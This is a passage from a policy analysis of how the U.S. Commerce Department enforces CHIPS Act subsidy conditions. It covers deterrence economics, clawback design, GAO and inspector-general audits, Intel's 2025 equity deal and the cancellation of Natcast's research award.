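The inequality is a simple version of the economist Gary Becker's general model of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. For an offender who cares only about the average result, a 90 percent chance of losing $1 billion is as bad as a 9 percent chance of losing $10 billion. Since catching offenders is expensive and raising a fine is cheap, the state can save money by checking rarely and punishing severely. GJLE's *Optimal Magnitude & Probability of Fines when Courts Dislike Punishment* (2018) gives an example in which an offense does harm of 100 and the largest possible fine is 2,000, so catching one offender in twenty is enough to make the expected fine equal the harm. Becker thought that similar savings might explain why English-speaking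 countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished criminals severely but caught few of them.

A subsidy funder cannot make up for weaker monitoring with a larger penalty, because it can take back only what it gave, perhaps with interest. If the agency cuts its monitoring and the chance of detection halves, it would have to double the award to keep the same deterrent. And if breaking the promise is worth more to the company than the whole award, the company will break it even if it is certain to be caught and made to repay every dollar. This could well happen under the CHIPS Act, where awards are small compared with the cost of the projects and some recipients have large businesses in China.

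In Becker's model, an offender's attitude to risk determines whether a larger penalty or a higher chance of detection deters more. Becker noted that judges commonly believed certainty of punishment deters more than severity, and studies of seven American felonies generally supported this view, which in the model implies that offenders like taking risks. If executives dislike risk, a given percentage increase in the penalty will deter them more than the same increase in the chance of detection. Felony statistics are a poor guide to whether a chipmaker's board likes or dislikes risk.

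### Companies that cannot pay

A company may also have too little money to repay even the award. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that people treat any liability above their assets as equal to their assets. A subsidiary from which the government can collect only $1 billion will therefore treat a $5 billion clawback as a $1 billion one.

A company that could not repay its whole award can still have a reason to keep its promise, as long as what it could lose, after allowing for the odds of losing it, exceeds what it would gain by breaking the promise. Shavell compared strict liability, where people pay for any accident they cause, with negligence, where they pay only if they took too little care. People with limited assets tend to behave better under negligence, because proper care frees them from liability completely instead of just making an accident less likely. In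 his model, they begin to take proper care while their assets are still smaller than the harm they could do. A clawback works like the negligence rule, since a company that keeps its promise owes nothing.

Shavell considered several remedies for companies with too little to lose. One is to require a minimum level of assets, but this would shut out some parties that could pay for the harm they are likely to cause, though not for the worst case. His example is a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars in damage but whose expected damage is about $100,000. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, raised the same objection to asset requirements. He also found that compulsory insurance weakens the incentive to be careful when insurers cannot observe what the insured party does. Insurance would work even less well against a deliberate breach,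 because the company would have paid the insurer to bear its penalty.

For subsidies, the most promising remedy is to make the parent company liable. Shavell argued that this reduces risk to the extent that the parent has assets at stake and can control the subsidiary. A parent usually meets the second condition because it decides where its group builds plants.

### A government that wants the plant

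When a government signs an award, it wants the company to believe that it will demand repayment after a breach. Once a breach has happened, the government may prefer not to, because a demand for $5 billion could stop a plant it still wants. Economists call such a threat time-inconsistent. A company that foresees the government's reluctance will not take the threat seriously.

The closest research concerns foreign aid. In *When is foreign aid policy credible*, Svensson modeled donors whose payments depend partly on how much the poor need help. Governments that receive aid anticipate this, so they have little incentive to improve the lives of the poor, and Svensson's preliminary statistics fit the prediction. Berlinschi (2014) observed that the World Bank almost never cancels programs, even when a government has plainly failed to meet the conditions. This may be because cutting off the money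 would hurt the people it was meant to help or, less charitably, because the recipient might then be unable to repay its earlier loans.

Both explanations also apply to subsidies. Workers may lose their jobs if an agency demands repayment, and an agency that has also lent to the company would put its own loan at risk. A large chipmaker depends far less on its funder than a poor country does, so repayment would do less damage. But officials are often still reluctant to demand it, as Planetizen's *Putting Business Incentives On A Leash* noted about American states with clawbacks.

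Such reluctance greatly reduces the company's expected loss. If the company thinks the agency will demand repayment one time in ten instead of six times in ten, c falls from 0.3 to about 0.05. With the award fully paid, the expected loss drops from $1.35 billion to $225 million.

The government's bargaining position may improve once the plant is running. While the plant is half built, the company can threaten to stop work, which makes the agency hesitate both to withhold money and to claw it back. Pollrich and Schmidt (2014), in *Optimal incentive contracts to avert firm relocation*, studied a regulator that offers a firm contracts in two successive periods to keep it from moving abroad. In their model, the firm can make an investment tied to its location. A finished chip plant is such an investment. Its owner is unlikely to abandon it over a debt it would owe even if it left, so an agency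 may be bolder about demanding repayment at about the time it runs out of money to withhold.

Governments can also make their threats more believable. Pasachoff (2014), in *Agency Enforcement of Spending Clause Statutes*, argued that federal agencies should threaten more often to cut off state and local grantees that break their conditions. Part of her case is that enforcement against one grantee shows the others that the agency is serious. An agency that loses one plant by demanding repayment might get better compliance from a dozen other companies. This works best when the other companies can see what happened, and the confidentiality of CHIPS filings makes that harder.

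Another approach is to make the funder worse off if it is lenient. Candel-Sánchez (2014), in *Incentives for Conditional Aid Effectiveness*, proposed payments to donor countries that depend on policy, which would give donors their own reason to enforce their conditions. The Secretary of Commerce's duty to report expansion violations to Congress is a milder version of this approach.

### Promises that a funder can prove

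An agency that demands repayment still has to show that the company made a promise and broke it. In *The Ideal Deal*, a handbook for local officials, Weber and Santacroce (2007) warn that a subsidy without an enforceable contract is in effect a gift. Duluth, Minnesota, issued $10 million in bonds to help a company buy and modernize a tool plant, and sued when the company decided to move equipment out. The court found that the two sides had discussed guaranteed employment levels but left them out of the final agreement. In Michigan, Ypsilanti and its county tried to recover $13.5 million in tax breaks from General Motors when it announced it would close a plant. They won at trial but lost on appeal, where the court treated the company's public statements as hopes and expectations. In both cases, c turned out to be zero.

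Roanoke, Virginia, did better. It promised a bank $500,000 to train 200 new workers and keep 359 existing jobs, under a contract that charged the bank $400 for each job it failed to create. The bank cut jobs and announced that it would close the operation, then refunded what it owed and agreed to create jobs at another branch. Weber and Santacroce count this as a success. The clause did get money back, but it did not stop the bank from cutting the jobs. If the bank had created none of the 200 new jobs, it would have owed $80,000, about a quarter of the $326,000 it had already drawn.

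### Why a smaller penalty may deter more

Roanoke's penalty was probably too small, but courts may be less willing to impose a very large one. *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines* (Andreoni 1991) showed that if courts convict only when they have no reasonable doubt, the chance of conviction falls as the penalty rises. Setting the maximum penalty for every offense may then encourage crime. GJLE reaches a similar result by assuming instead that courts dislike severe punishment and sometimes acquit to avoid it.

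Neither model was built for subsidies. The effect may be weaker in court, because a grant dispute does not normally require proof beyond reasonable doubt. It could still be strong among officials, who must decide whether to open a case that might end in a $5 billion demand over a few thousand extra wafers.

Suppose a company that has received its whole $5 billion award can gain $300 million by going slightly over its limit. If full repayment is the only remedy and the agency recovers it one time in twenty, the expected loss is $250 million, and the company goes ahead. If the agency can instead take back $1 billion and succeeds half the time, the expected loss is $500 million, and the company complies. The smaller penalty is the stronger deterrent only if it is much easier to enforce, which is plausible but would need evidence.

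Full forfeiture also gives a company no reason to stop once it has started violating the terms. A chipmaker that goes from 6 percent to 60 owes no more, though it is more likely to be caught. State and local clawbacks often avoid this by increasing the repayment in steps. *Key Reforms*, by the American subsidy monitor Good Jobs First, describes a common design in which a company that falls 10 percent short of its goal repays 10 percent, while one that leaves the state repays everything with interest. Companies prefer such schemes because a full clawback can make them return the whole sum even after they have delivered part of what they promised. *Owens-Brockway, VWS, and the Problem of 100% Clawbacks*, a column by a business tax lawyer (Boch, 2015), discusses such a case.

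Proportional repayment works better for job targets than for national security conditions. A town that gets 90 of 100 promised jobs has received most of what it paid for, but a company that shares a sensitive process in the ninth year may undo most of the value of eight years' restraint. The case for full forfeiture is stronger for sharing technology than for adding a production line, and the CHIPS Act roughly follows this division. But because the parties negotiate mitigation agreements after a breach, a company cannot work out in advance how much it would have to repay for a small one, and it will underestimate the amount if it is confident in its lobbyists.

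Besides clawbacks, funders can use penalties, rescissions and recalibrations, which Ledebur and Woodward (1990) discussed in *Adding a Stick to the Carrot*, an early American study of clawbacks. As the terms are usually used, a rescission cancels the agreement, so it mainly threatens money that hasn't been paid yet. A recalibration adjusts the subsidy when circumstances change, which lets an agency respond to a small failure without demanding full repayment. A penalty is an extra charge, and only a penalty can cost a company more than the subsidy was worth. It would therefore remove the ceiling on deterrence, if companies would still sign.

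### The price of strict conditions

In *Industrial Policy with Conditionalities*, Mazzucato and Rodrik (2023) use "conditionality" to mean what a government asks of a company beyond what the subsidy directly rewards. If a company takes money to build a plant, building the plant is only a response to the incentive, and the condition is whatever else the company must do, which it may see as a burden. They classify conditions by the conduct targeted, whether the terms are fixed or negotiable, how the government and the company share risks and rewards, and whether compliance can be measured. In a commentary on the paper, Pamilih cites the CHIPS Act's limit on material expansion when discussing measurement.

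Mazzucato and Rodrik also borrow an idea from the sociologist Peter Evans, who argued that a government must be close enough to companies to understand them and independent enough to discipline them. In the inequality, closeness raises p, and independence raises w and c. The two can conflict, since officials who talk to a company every week may find it harder to bankrupt it. South Korea and Taiwan managed both in the 1960s, when they tied cheap credit and tax breaks to explicit export targets. These examples are suggestive, but Mazzucato and Rodrik set out to describe how conditions vary, not to measure their effects.

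If conditions cost companies money, strict ones should make them ask for larger subsidies or not apply. A chipmaker that could earn $1 billion by expanding in China will want about $1 billion more to give that up. Mazzucato and Rodrik themselves warn that a "shopping list" of conditions can stifle innovation. NEIS Center's *Industrial Policy Conditionality* adds that limits on where companies may expand can alienate allies and break up supply chains.

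Clawbacks may even make companies perform worse. According to the John Locke Foundation's *Clawback contracts are costly* (2020), a working paper by Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank found that car dealers whose contracts resembled clawbacks sold 5 percent fewer vehicles than dealers on financially identical terms without the clawback structure. The foundation used the finding to argue for paying companies only after they succeed. This result is a warning about using clawbacks to encourage effort, but it is less relevant to a promise to refrain from something.

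The higher price is easier to justify because the condition mainly raises it for companies that would otherwise have expanded in China. A company with no such plans gives up little by promising not to expand there. If a company that does have such plans declines the award, the government learns about them before spending anything. If it accepts a larger award, the extra money buys restraint that a cheaper subsidy without conditions would not have bought. Even *The Costs of Conditionality*, a case study of jointly funded European industrial projects, accepts that conditions are key to steering markets effectively.

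This reply is much weaker when only a few companies can build what the government wants. The American Prospect quotes a specialist who points out that desirable firms can negotiate their terms. Weber, in a chapter on local bargaining, likewise describes some governments as hostages to business, while others get better deals. *Local Governments as Risk Takers and Risk Reducers*, a survey of more than 1,600 local governments, found that those giving more in subsidies tended to use more controls. The same pattern would appear if companies demanded larger subsidies in return for accepting strict terms.

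Funders can lower the price by offering firms a choice. Reid, writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, describes newer programs that offer several ways to comply, but says there is little evidence so far on how well they work. A ban on expansion allows fewer options, but a funder could let the company choose between accepting later payments and having its parent guarantee repayment.

A company that sees almost no chance of having to repay a subsidy will agree to almost any condition, so a funder should worry more when companies accept a condition easily than when they resist it. Chipmakers fought hard over the 5 and 10 percent limits in the CHIPS rule, which suggests they thought Commerce might enforce them.

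## What audits show about the monitoring of CHIPS awards

Official audits offer little evidence on whether Commerce enforces the guardrails, because they contain almost nothing about what recipients do in China. They do show that Commerce checks construction work carefully before paying for it.

### Paying for finished work

GAO published its first audit of the awards in December 2025. Its staff read the funding notices, evaluations and agreements for the 40 projects Commerce had funded between September 2024 and July 2025, and interviewed officials. The awards covered between 4.6 and 38.8 percent of a project's expected capital spending, with a median of 14.2 percent. The companies supplied the spending estimates, so the shares will be inaccurate if those estimates are wrong.

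A company spends its own money first. When it reaches a milestone, such as finishing a building, installing equipment or producing a minimum number of chips, it sends Commerce proof, and Commerce reimburses part of the cost. By July 2025, companies had submitted 35 payment requests, 24 for milestones and 11 for workforce training. Commerce had verified 18 and paid out $6 billion, and was still reviewing the other 17.

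GAO's second audit, published in August 2026, found that by April of that year Commerce had paid $13.1 billion of the $31.2 billion it had awarded in direct funding, or 42 percent. Intel had received $7.865 billion of that, its whole award, because Commerce had rewritten the agreement to pay for costs Intel had already incurred. Commerce therefore has nothing left to withhold from Intel under that award. The other recipients had received about $5.2 billion of their $23.3 billion, or 22 percent, so Commerce could still withhold more than three-quarters of the money it had promised them.

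Eleven companies had received payments for completing 24 milestones. They had finished about half of these by the anticipated date. GAO found that they had completed all 24 by their contractual due dates, but four had no due date, so this finding applies to only 20. Another 125 milestones were in progress, and none had reached its due date. Nine had passed their anticipated dates, but companies lose no money for that. This is a good record, but most of the deadlines are still to come. GAO's counts exclude Intel's milestones and seven projects that Commerce funded after April.

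In the first audit, 24 was the number of completion reports companies had submitted, while in the second it was the number of completed milestones for which Commerce had paid, excluding Intel's. Because the audits counted different things, the matching figures do not mean that progress had stopped.

GAO also compared the milestone payments with the sums in the agreements. Eighteen matched, one was $9 million higher, and five were lower by an average of $15.4 million. Commerce had adjusted some payments because a company's costs differed from the forecast, which suggests that officials read the paperwork closely.

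### Fourteen amended agreements

Between January 2025 and April 2026, Commerce amended its agreements with 14 recipients. Nine obtained changes to their workforce activities, including removing requirements to provide childcare. Another amendment let a company move its project to a different parcel in the same state. Only two companies changed milestone dates.

Commerce also dropped profit-sharing terms for two projects and revised them for a third. Under these terms, a company pays the government part of any profit above a set threshold. Commerce had introduced them to discourage applicants from understating their expected profits to get a larger award. GAO does not mention any change to the guardrails. Still, these amendments show that Commerce will renegotiate the conditions of a signed award, and a company that has obtained one change may reasonably expect to get another.

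A separate CHIPS research program shows that a company can lose funding without missing a milestone. Commerce paid one recipient about $11.3 million for milestones it had completed through April 2025. In May, officials began considering how to align the program with the new administration's priorities. The recipient kept completing milestones until February 2026 but received no payment for them, and then stopped work. Companies that expect to go unpaid even if they meet their milestones have less reason to comply.

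### Fraud controls on paper

GAO's *Federal Awards* (2025), released in January 2026, is an audit of fraud controls in five federal programs, including the CHIPS fund. GAO chose nine practices from federal guidance and checked whether each program had written procedures for them. It gave partial credit to a program that could show it followed a practice but had no written procedure for it.

The CHIPS fund fully met eight of the nine, including risk-based monitoring. A program that supports schools and libraries met all nine, while the Department of Energy's hydrogen program fell short on five. GAO's ratings show that Commerce had a documented fraud-risk profile for the CHIPS fund, although MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that it lacked one.

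The missing practice was considering recovery audits, in which reviewers search payment records for overpayments. Federal agencies must consider one for any program that spends at least $1 million a year. Commerce officials told GAO they understood that recovery audits took place after someone had identified fraud. They had found no overpayments in the CHIPS program and planned to formally consider recovery audits after making more payments. Commerce was the only agency that did not agree with GAO's recommendations.

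The gap in recovery audits matters little for the guardrails, because such an audit can find an invoice that Commerce paid twice but not a new production line in China. The eight good marks are not very reassuring, because GAO judged how Commerce had designed its controls, not how well officials carried them out. For the risk assessment and the antifraud strategy, it also relied on documents written before Commerce made the awards.

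### Fewer staff and a new parent office

Monitoring procedures need staff to carry them out. Commerce OIG's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Department of Commerce* (2025) reports that the CHIPS Program Office lost more than half its employees in 2025 because of government-wide staff cuts, a figure that came from NIST's personnel office. The inspector general did not say how many of those who left had monitored awards, but some almost certainly had. In May 2024, an audit by the inspector general had found that the CHIPS program had no comprehensive workforce plan.

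The cuts came just as monitoring was beginning. Commerce had announced 18 awards, worth up to $30.5 billion, in the nine weeks from 15 November 2024 to 17 January 2025. The inspector general warned that finalizing so many agreements so quickly increased the risk of insufficient checks, compliance gaps and later modifications. The 14 amended agreements are consistent with that warning, although a change of administration would probably have led to some of the amendments anyway.

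The inspector general was also concerned about the type of agreement. CHIPS awards mainly use agreements that are not federal contracts, grants or cooperative agreements and are exempt from many procurement rules. These agreements sped up the awards and gave Commerce more freedom to set terms, but they make consistent accountability harder and limit what outsiders can learn.

On 31 March 2025, President Trump created the United States Investment Accelerator within the Department of Commerce and put it in charge of the CHIPS Program Office. The Accelerator is meant to help investors with projects worth more than $1 billion, partly by reducing regulatory burdens, and to negotiate better terms for taxpayers. The inspector general noted that the change might alter how the CHIPS office deals with recipients. An office trying to attract investment has a reason to stay on good terms with companies,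 which could make it slower to demand money back. But the mandate to negotiate better terms may also lead to stricter agreements.

Commerce has also begun to take shares in some recipients. USA Rare Earth gave the government equity valued at $277 million in return for a grant of the same size, according to GAO. Demanding repayment from such a company would probably lower the value of Commerce's own shares.

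### What the public record leaves out

An outsider cannot tell whether a company has expanded a Chinese plant beyond its limit, because the plant's baseline capacity is in an unpublished agreement and the company's notifications are confidential.

GAO's auditors examined the award agreements but published nothing about the baselines. Their first report covered which projects Commerce chose and how it set the award amounts, and their second covered the projects' progress and the state of the research programs. Neither was intended to audit the guardrails. GAO also withheld details of several equity agreements as proprietary, and it might have treated plant capacities the same way.

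There is some evidence of security monitoring. Before making awards, Commerce officials examined applicants' foreign ties, supplier networks and cybersecurity procedures. They told GAO that they also work with the Department of Justice to monitor recipients and projects for national-security threats. Some agreements encourage companies to build relationships with the Federal Bureau of Investigation and join its intelligence-sharing programs. These contacts could help Commerce discover a forbidden research partnership, but GAO gave no figures on how often they produce useful information.

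Congress did provide for an audit of the guardrails. In Commerce OIG's *Commerce CHIPS Act Programs*, a status report from June 2025, the inspector general listed the questions that the law requires the office to assess. Three of them bear directly on the guardrails:

- whether recipients received sufficient guidance about a violation of the required agreement
- whether the Secretary of Commerce notified Congress of violations on time
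- whether the Secretary sufficiently reviewed companies that used the listed exceptions

The status report did not answer these questions. It described applications and awards from August 2022 to January 2025 and made no recommendations. The inspector general began the first required audit in February 2025, but it concerns whether recipients were eligible for their awards. In its December 2025 report on the department's challenges, Commerce OIG mentioned no audit of the guardrails, but it warned that foreign entities of concern might benefit from the program by doing research with American companies. An audit of these three questions would be especially valuable because it could draw on records that the public cannot see.

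Until then, Commerce may have to depend heavily on tips. The inspector general cited a 2024 study of 1,921 fraud cases, 43 percent of which were detected through tips. More than half of the tips came from employees and about a third from outsiders such as customers, suppliers and competitors. Tips may also expose guardrail violations, but these are harder to recognize than fraud. An engineer at a Chinese plant can see a new cleanroom but, without knowing the baseline, cannot tell whether it exceeds the limit.

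### No known guardrail case

None of these audits mentions a recovery, a formal review or a mitigation agreement under either guardrail, and no public record of one was known as of December 2026. Commerce did reclaim most of the money it had paid to Natcast, a research organization, but because it considered the award void, not because Natcast had broken a guardrail.

The simplest explanation is that every company has complied. Most recipients are about two years into a ten-year restriction, and a new chip plant can take two to five years to become operational. Some have little opportunity to break the Expansion Clawback. For example, Edwards makes vacuum pumps and Hemlock makes polysilicon, and neither activity counts as chip manufacturing under the rule. Companies with more to gain from expanding in China also have good reason to wait, since most are still owed money.

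The record would look much the same if Commerce were missing violations. It has fewer staff, it checks projects in the United States most thoroughly, and companies don't have to notify it of research partnerships or technology licenses. It might also miss a modest addition to an existing Chinese plant.

Commerce may also have noticed a possible violation and chosen not to act. GAO reported that when Commerce set the size of the awards, it noted in its documents that it might be able to recover money from a terminated project, but that reinvesting the money elsewhere would take more time and cost more. Officials who thought the same way about a guardrail violation could settle it informally, and without a formal review, outsiders might find no evidence of it.

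The absence of public cases proves little, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 20 companies each have a 5 percent chance of breaking a guardrail each year. If Commerce detects 90 percent of violations and acts publicly on 90 percent of those, the chance of seeing no case in two years is about 19 percent. If it detects only 30 percent and acts publicly on half of those, the chance is about 74 percent. If every company complies, the chance is 100 percent. The absence of cases is therefore moderate evidence against frequent violations combined with vigilant enforcement, but it does little to show whether the cause is compliance or weak enforcement.

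Commerce could make the record more informative by publishing the number of notifications it receives and reviews it opens each year, without naming the companies. It originally expected up to ten notifications a year. If it has received none, either companies are not planning to expand in China or they are not reporting their plans. If it has received several and the companies dropped their plans after Commerce objected, that would be the best evidence so far that the threat of a clawback works.

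## What happened when CHIPS conditions were tested

In August 2025, Commerce released Intel, the largest recipient of CHIPS money, from most of the conditions on its award. That month it also canceled its award to Natcast, the nonprofit running the main CHIPS research center. These two cases are the best available evidence of how officials behave when they want to change or end an award, though neither involved a broken guardrail. It is harder to tell whether the guardrails restrained the chipmakers that own plants in China, because several other pressures have kept them from expanding there.

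### Intel's award as signed

Intel and Commerce signed an agreement on 25 November 2024 worth up to $7.865 billion. It included $3.94 billion for three plants in Arizona, $1.86 billion for Oregon, $1.5 billion for Ohio, $500 million for New Mexico and $65 million for workforce programs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel and U.S. ink funding contract*, the government cut the award by more than $600 million, from a planned maximum of $8.5 billion, after Intel postponed its Ohio plant by several years and warned of weaker demand. Commerce did not need a clawback to make the cut because it had not yet signed the award.

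Under Intel's *Direct Funding Agreement* (2024), if Intel missed a project's clawback date, Commerce could recover the money gradually, taking into account how much longer Intel needed, how much the plant was already producing and why it was late. If Intel was likely to finish within a year of that date, Commerce could take back at most 20 percent. So if Intel had received all $1.5 billion for Ohio and was going to finish nine months late, it would have owed at most $300 million.

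The guardrail remedies were stronger. In most disputes, Commerce had to suspend its main remedies for up to 180 days while the two sides tried to settle, but this delay did not apply to its guardrail powers. Commerce could also ask a court to order Intel to obey the guardrails, without proving that a breach had caused damage. Such an order could stop an expansion that a demand for repayment would only make more expensive.

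The agreement capped Intel's total liability at the money it had received, except for fraud and certain third-party claims. Intel could also resolve a clawback event by repaying all the money concerned and giving up the part not yet paid out, unless it had caused the event in order to use this right. Repayment would settle that default, but Intel would still have to obey the guardrails.

### Payments on hold

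The new administration began reviewing the awards in early 2025. Engadget's *Trump administration reportedly eyes renegotiating CHIPS Act awards* relays a Reuters report that the White House planned to renegotiate some of them and had indicated that some scheduled payments would be late. GlobalWafers, a Taiwanese company due to receive $406 million, said the CHIPS office had told it that certain conditions did not align with President Trump's executive orders. The White House objected to requirements on union labor and childcare. It was also unhappy that some companies, including Intel, had announced expansions in China after the government chose them for awards.

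By March, when Trump told Congress that the CHIPS Act was "a horrible, horrible thing", Intel had received about $2.2 billion. The administration held back the rest, saying it was renegotiating, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why did Intel give the US government a 10% stake?*, which draws on reporting by WIRED.

It is unclear how much of the remaining $5.7 billion was overdue, because Intel had not yet reached some of its milestones. An Intel shareholder who later sued claims that the company had already earned the money or had a right to it. Commerce was entitled to wait if Intel had not finished the work, but if the shareholder is correct, the government was failing to keep its side of the agreement.

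On 7 August 2025, Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his ties to Chinese companies. Tan met Trump at the White House four days later. Trump has since said he told Tan that the United States should be given 10 percent of Intel, and that Tan replied he would consider it. On 18 August, a Commerce lawyer called Intel's chief financial officer and offered to release the money in exchange for about a tenth of the company. Intel signed on 22 August.

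### What the August deal removed

Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a securities filing of 22 August, describes the exchange. The government agreed to pay the remaining $5.695 billion of the CHIPS award early, and to pay about $3.2 billion under Secure Enclave, a separate program to make chips for national security, once Intel met that program's conditions. In return, Intel agreed to issue up to 433.3 million shares, or 9.9 percent of the company. It placed more than a third in escrow, for release to the government as the Secure Enclave payments arrive.

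In a press release the same day, Intel announced that the "claw-back and profit-sharing provisions" on the $2.2 billion already paid would be "eliminated". The contract that the two sides signed five days later removed fewer conditions. In its *Form 8-K* (2025) of 27 August, Intel told investors that the restrictions on expanding in certain countries, and on joint research and licensing with certain foreign parties, would continue to apply. If Intel broke these China guardrails, it might have to repay some or all of the award, which includes the $2.2 billion.

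The contract itself, Intel's *Implementing Amendment to Direct Funding Agreement* (2025), changed the main conditions as follows.

| Condition in the 2024 agreement | After the amendment |
|---|---|
| Complete a milestone before each payment | Removed |
| Finish each project by its clawback date | Kept, but redefined so that Intel had already met it |
| Share profits above a threshold | Removed |
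| Report regularly on progress | Removed |
| Follow workforce policies | Removed, except where the law requires them |
| Spend the money only on eligible uses | Kept |
| Avoid forbidden dealings with foreign entities of concern | Kept until the projects were complete |
| Obey the expansion and technology guardrails | Kept in full |

The clawback for late projects no longer has any practical effect. Each project now counts as complete once Intel's eligible spending across all its projects reaches the total award. Intel certified that it had already reached that amount. Commerce cannot recover anything under this clause, even if the Ohio plant never opens.

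The parties may have kept the clawback clause, though it no longer had any effect, because Congress requires CHIPS awards to include one. The original agreement also made any change to a clawback date subject to the Act's rules on waivers and notice to Congress. The amendment kept the dates but changed what counted as completion. This had the same effect on Intel as if Commerce had waived the deadlines.

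The restriction on foreign entities of concern may also have no effect. It applies only during a "period of performance", which ends when the projects are complete. GAO found that Commerce considered all six projects complete when it amended the award, so on a literal reading the restriction had already expired when the parties agreed to keep it. The Expansion Clawback is less vulnerable to early expiry because Congress set its ten-year term, which for Intel runs until November 2034. The Technology Clawback lasts for the term of the award. Intel confirmed that it still applies but did not give an end date, and treating the projects as complete may have shortened it.

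Commerce had agreed to discharge Intel's obligations "to the maximum extent permissible under applicable law". Most of the conditions that survived were those Congress had required. Commerce had negotiated the milestones and profit-sharing terms itself, so it could give them up. This is a strong argument for putting a long-term condition in a statute. The statute should also define the terms the condition depends on, since the parties kept the deadline clawback but defeated it by redefining "complete".

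Intel's $7.865 billion was about 60 percent of the $13.1 billion that Commerce had paid to all recipients by April 2026, so the guardrails are the main conditions still in force for most of the money paid so far. Commerce no longer receives progress reports on Intel's original milestones, and its Intel shares do not come with a board seat or information rights.

### Shares and a warrant

The government keeps its Intel shares however Intel behaves, so they give Intel no reason to comply with the guardrails. The shares could, however, affect the government's willingness to enforce them. *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give*, a Los Angeles Times opinion column, values the full stake at $27.1 billion, based on a share price of $62.54 in late 2026. At that price, a 29 percent fall in Intel's shares would cost the government as much as it could recover by reclaiming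 the whole CHIPS award.

But repayment alone should not cause such a fall. If 9.9 percent of Intel is worth $27.1 billion, the whole company is worth about $270 billion, and the award is only 3 percent of that. The shares would probably fall further if the government found that Intel had broken a national-security condition and customers then left. Officials who have publicly celebrated the stake's rising value may be reluctant to make such a finding, even if the recovered money would more than cover the loss.

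The deal also gave the government a warrant, a right to buy more shares at a fixed price. If Intel's stake in its foundry business (the part that makes chips for other companies) falls below 51 percent within five years, the government can buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. At a share price of $62.54, this right would be worth about $10.2 billion, mostly at the expense of Intel's other shareholders. That is more than the entire CHIPS award, so the warrant can be a harsher penalty for Intel than a clawback.

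The warrant is worth little if Intel's shares fall to around $20, which is also when Intel might be most tempted to sell its factories. It also does not help enforce the guardrails, because an expansion in China would not entitle the government to exercise it. Still, a funder could tie a similar warrant to other kinds of breach.

### The shareholder suit

On 5 March 2026, Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, sued on the company's behalf in a Delaware court. The defendants include Tan, the other directors and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The D&O Diary's *Intel derivative suit tests governance implications of government equity stakes* (2026) reports that Paisner accuses Tan and the board of breaching their duties to the company. He also alleges that the contract is void because no law authorized the government to acquire the stock. Commerce moved the case to federal court in April,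 according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026).

In November, WIRED reported on documents unsealed in the case, which Stan (2026) summarized in *‘Rejection will have consequences’*. According to Intel's notes of a call with David Shapiro, the Commerce lawyer, he warned the company not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Shapiro accepted that the directors could refuse, according to a summary prepared for them, but told them that refusal would have consequences he could not predict. He also advised them to consider the benefits of having the administration on their side, including with customers. The board's minutes describe the proposed economic terms as unattractive in their current form.

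Paisner alleges that the board "caved to the government's extortion". He also claims that its outside lawyers had a conflict of interest because they had promised the president free legal work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lawsuit alleges Trump strong-armed Intel*. Intel disputes these allegations and argues in its motion to dismiss that the board negotiated and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. Commerce maintains that the CHIPS Act lets it enter into whatever transactions are necessary.

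The Los Angeles Times column gives Intel's account some support. It says the government's term sheet included warrants on a further 9.9 percent of the company, while the final warrant covers about 5 percent. If the column describes the term sheet correctly, the board did win a concession. But it approved the deal only four days after Shapiro's call, and it gave up the full 9.9 percent in shares.

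The court was due to hear the case on 10 December 2026, and no outcome was known at the start of that month. When Intel announced the deal, it warned investors that a court, Congress or a later administration could find the deal unauthorized or void. If that happened, the parties would have to resolve whether the old milestones applied again, after more than a year in which Intel had no duty to meet them.

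Even on Intel's account, Commerce used unpaid funds to obtain something Intel had never promised. This is good evidence that withholding money gives a government leverage. But Commerce did not first have to show that Intel had broken a promise, which weakens recipients' incentive to keep their promises. Future recipients may also insist on receiving more of the money early, leaving the government less to withhold.

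### Natcast and the research awards

Commerce had awarded Natcast $7.4 billion to run the National Semiconductor Technology Center, in agreements signed between November 2023 and January 2025. Natcast had signed up 200 companies and universities as members and had awarded another nonprofit $825 million to run a research center for extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method used to print the most advanced chips.

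In August 2025, Commerce wrote to Natcast to cancel the award. After consulting the Department of Justice, it had concluded that the agreement was void because the creation of Natcast violated the Government Corporation Control Act. Under that act, an agency cannot set up a corporation to act on its behalf unless Congress has specifically authorized it.

Commerce argued that there had never been a valid agreement, so it did not need a clawback clause or evidence that Natcast had performed badly. It alleged no fault that Natcast could have corrected to save its award.

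Natcast laid off its entire staff and closed in September 2025. Commerce recovered most of what it had paid, but not the $64.1 million that had already gone to third parties for costs such as leases. This suggests that much of the money was still unspent, which would have made it easier to recover. Commerce usually reimburses chipmakers for money they have already spent, so they hold no similar unspent grant money that it could take back. The Natcast recovery is therefore weak evidence that Commerce could collect several billion dollars from a manufacturer.

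Policy also played a part. Commerce officials told GAO that they had changed their approach to the research center to match the administration's priorities. The legal argument may still be correct, but an administration that valued Natcast might have looked for a way to fix Natcast's legal status.

Commerce ended other research awards without claiming they were illegal. In December 2025, it terminated a $285 million award to the Semiconductor Research Corporation, a nonprofit, "for convenience", which means it did not have to allege fault. Commerce had already paid out $17.3 million that year. The nonprofit laid off more than two-thirds of its employees. In April 2026, Commerce terminated a $100 million award for research on chip packaging before paying any of it.

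Altogether, Commerce canceled awards worth about $7.8 billion of the $11 billion that Congress had appropriated for research. It now plans to run the technology center itself. GAO found that Commerce had lost at least two years of planning time because of the change, in addition to the $64.1 million. An agency that cancels an award also has to find another way to get the work done, and Commerce still lacked a detailed plan for this a year later.

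### Chipmakers with plants in China

The guardrails matter most to recipients that already manufacture in China. Samsung makes flash storage in Xi'an. SK hynix makes working memory in Wuxi and flash storage in Dalian. TSMC makes older logic chips in Nanjing and Shanghai, and Micron packages memory chips in Xi'an. All four signed CHIPS awards in November or December 2024. Intel packages and tests chips in Chengdu.

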